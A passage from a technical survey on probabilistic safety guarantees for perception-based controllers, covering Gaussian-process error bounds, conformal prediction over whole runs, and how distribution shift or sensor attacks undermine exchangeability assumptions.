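These conditions are sufficient for an attack to exist. They show that neither ISS nor a small network error is a defence in itself, but not that every perception-based machine is vulnerable. A supervisor such as PASTA does not help if it processes the same false scan as the network. Khazraei and colleagues note that the attacker may have to falsify other sensors as well as the camera, so an independent sensor that the attacker cannot reach may prevent the attack.

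### Bounds that hold with high probability

When no attacker is involved, engineers often replace the worst-case bound with one that holds with high probability. They can compute this bound from test data without knowing any Lipschitz constants or building a grid that covers every state. However, the bound will fail in some cases, and engineers usually cannot tell in advance which ones.

In *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022) fitted a Gaussian process to pairs of perceived and true states. A Gaussian process describes an unknown function by a mean and a standard deviation at every input. Here, the mean corrects the network's systematic bias, and the standard deviation is larger where the network is less reliable. Together they give an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with 95% probability.

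They then trained a neural controller together with a barrier function so that the barrier condition would hold for every state in the ellipsoid. When training failed because the ellipsoid was too large, the algorithm collected more samples.

One test used a simulated car in CARLA that had to stay within 3.5 metres of the centre of its lane. Each ten-second run started from a state in which the car would leave the lane within a second without steering. With a controller trained to trust the network's estimates, the car left the lane in 61% of runs. The Gaussian process lowered this share, and adaptive sampling needed less data than uniform sampling to achieve the improvement.

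Sun and colleagues caution that the 95% figure applies to each state separately, not to a whole trajectory. It also depends on the Gaussian model being right. Training penalises violations of the barrier condition only at sampled states, so it does not rule out violations between them.

### From single steps to whole runs

The difference between a step and a trajectory is large. Suppose each estimate stays within its error bound with 99% probability and the errors are independent. The probability that all 100 estimates in a run stay within the bound is

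0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Suppose each estimate has a 99% chance of staying within its error bound, and the safety proof requires every estimate to do so. At ten estimates per second, the proof would apply to only 37% of ten-second drives if violations were independent, and to 99% if they all occurred in the same 1% of drives. If nothing is known about how the errors depend on one another, the guaranteed probability is only 1 − 100 × 0.01, which is zero. Guaranteeing 99% for the whole drive without that knowledge would require 99.99% at each step.

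Safety filters that accept a small risk at every step have the same problem. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) analyses a filter that allows an action only if its risk is at most λ. Even when perception is perfect and the filter always leaves some action available, the paper's bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows.

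The remedy is to calibrate on whole runs using conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no model of the error distribution. The engineer records runs with known true states and takes the largest error in each run as its score. If a new run comes from the same process, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all the scores. With 99 recorded runs, the 95th smallest recorded score therefore bounds the error throughout the new run with a probability of at least 95%, even if errors within a run depend strongly on one another.

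Calibrating for the whole run at once also takes far fewer recorded runs. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99, whereas calibrating each of the 100 steps separately to 99.99% would require at least 9,999.

In *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, Jahanshahi and Chen (2026) applied this to a simulated robot that had to avoid obstacles for five seconds. They obtained a 95% error bound of 0.0742 from 500 recorded runs, enlarged the obstacles accordingly and computed a safety filter. The robot's state estimate came from a simple observer without a neural network, but the calibration would work the same way for a neural network estimator.

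Bounds for whole runs can also vary with the state. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* divides the track of the small LiDAR racing car into nine regions with separate bounds. Dividing the 5% risk among nine regions loosens the bounds less than dividing it among 50 time steps. In 2,000 new runs, the errors stayed within their bounds 97.5% of the time. The team could verify that the car stays at least about 21 centimetres from the walls, compared with 20 for bounds that vary with time. The gain is small, and the verification took 212 hours.

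### When operation differs from calibration

Conformal prediction requires the new run to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that the order of the runs carries no information. Conditions missing from the training data do not violate this requirement if the calibration data include them. In the same paper's mountain car test, the network had trained on sharp images, but the calibration and test runs both used blurred ones. The best bounds still covered 95.2% of the test runs. The guarantee would not have applied if the blur had appeared only after calibration.

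In Jahanshahi and Chen's robot example, the observer estimates velocity by adding up the commanded accelerations, and an outside disturbance can change the real acceleration by up to 0.1 in each direction. The disturbance was random in the calibration runs, so its effects largely cancelled out. A worst-case bound would have to allow for a steady push of the permitted strength, which would cause a velocity error of 0.5 within five seconds, almost seven times the calibrated bound. Jahanshahi and Chen also assume that the error grows by at most 0.0146 per second between samples, although the disturbance alone can change the velocity error by 0.1 per second.

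The controller can also break exchangeability. A larger error bound makes a safety filter more cautious, so the machine visits different states, where the network may make different errors. Jahanshahi and Chen therefore record their runs with the filter active and repeat the calibration until the bound stops changing.

Scarbro and colleagues' network returns a set of possible states, and a filter allows only actions that are acceptable for all of them. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% or more enlarged these sets so much that the simulated robot often had no permitted action. They calibrated the network on images from random positions on a taxiway, and they make no claim about overall safety with imperfect perception.

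*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) adds a test for unfamiliar situations, which fits an ellipsoid around the encoded calibration images and flags any image whose encoding falls outside it. The test can detect fog, but the repainted stripe would probably pass because it looks like the old one. The guarantee still assumes that the errors in operation are exchangeable with those in calibration.

An attacker deliberately breaks that assumption. An engineer could use a conformal bound for whole runs as GUARDIAN's b. The safety theorem would then hold with the same probability as the bound, if the network's errors on unaltered images remained exchangeable with those in calibration. But an attack that pushes an aircraft towards the edge of the runway takes it to positions rare in the calibration runs, where the network may be less accurate even on unaltered images.
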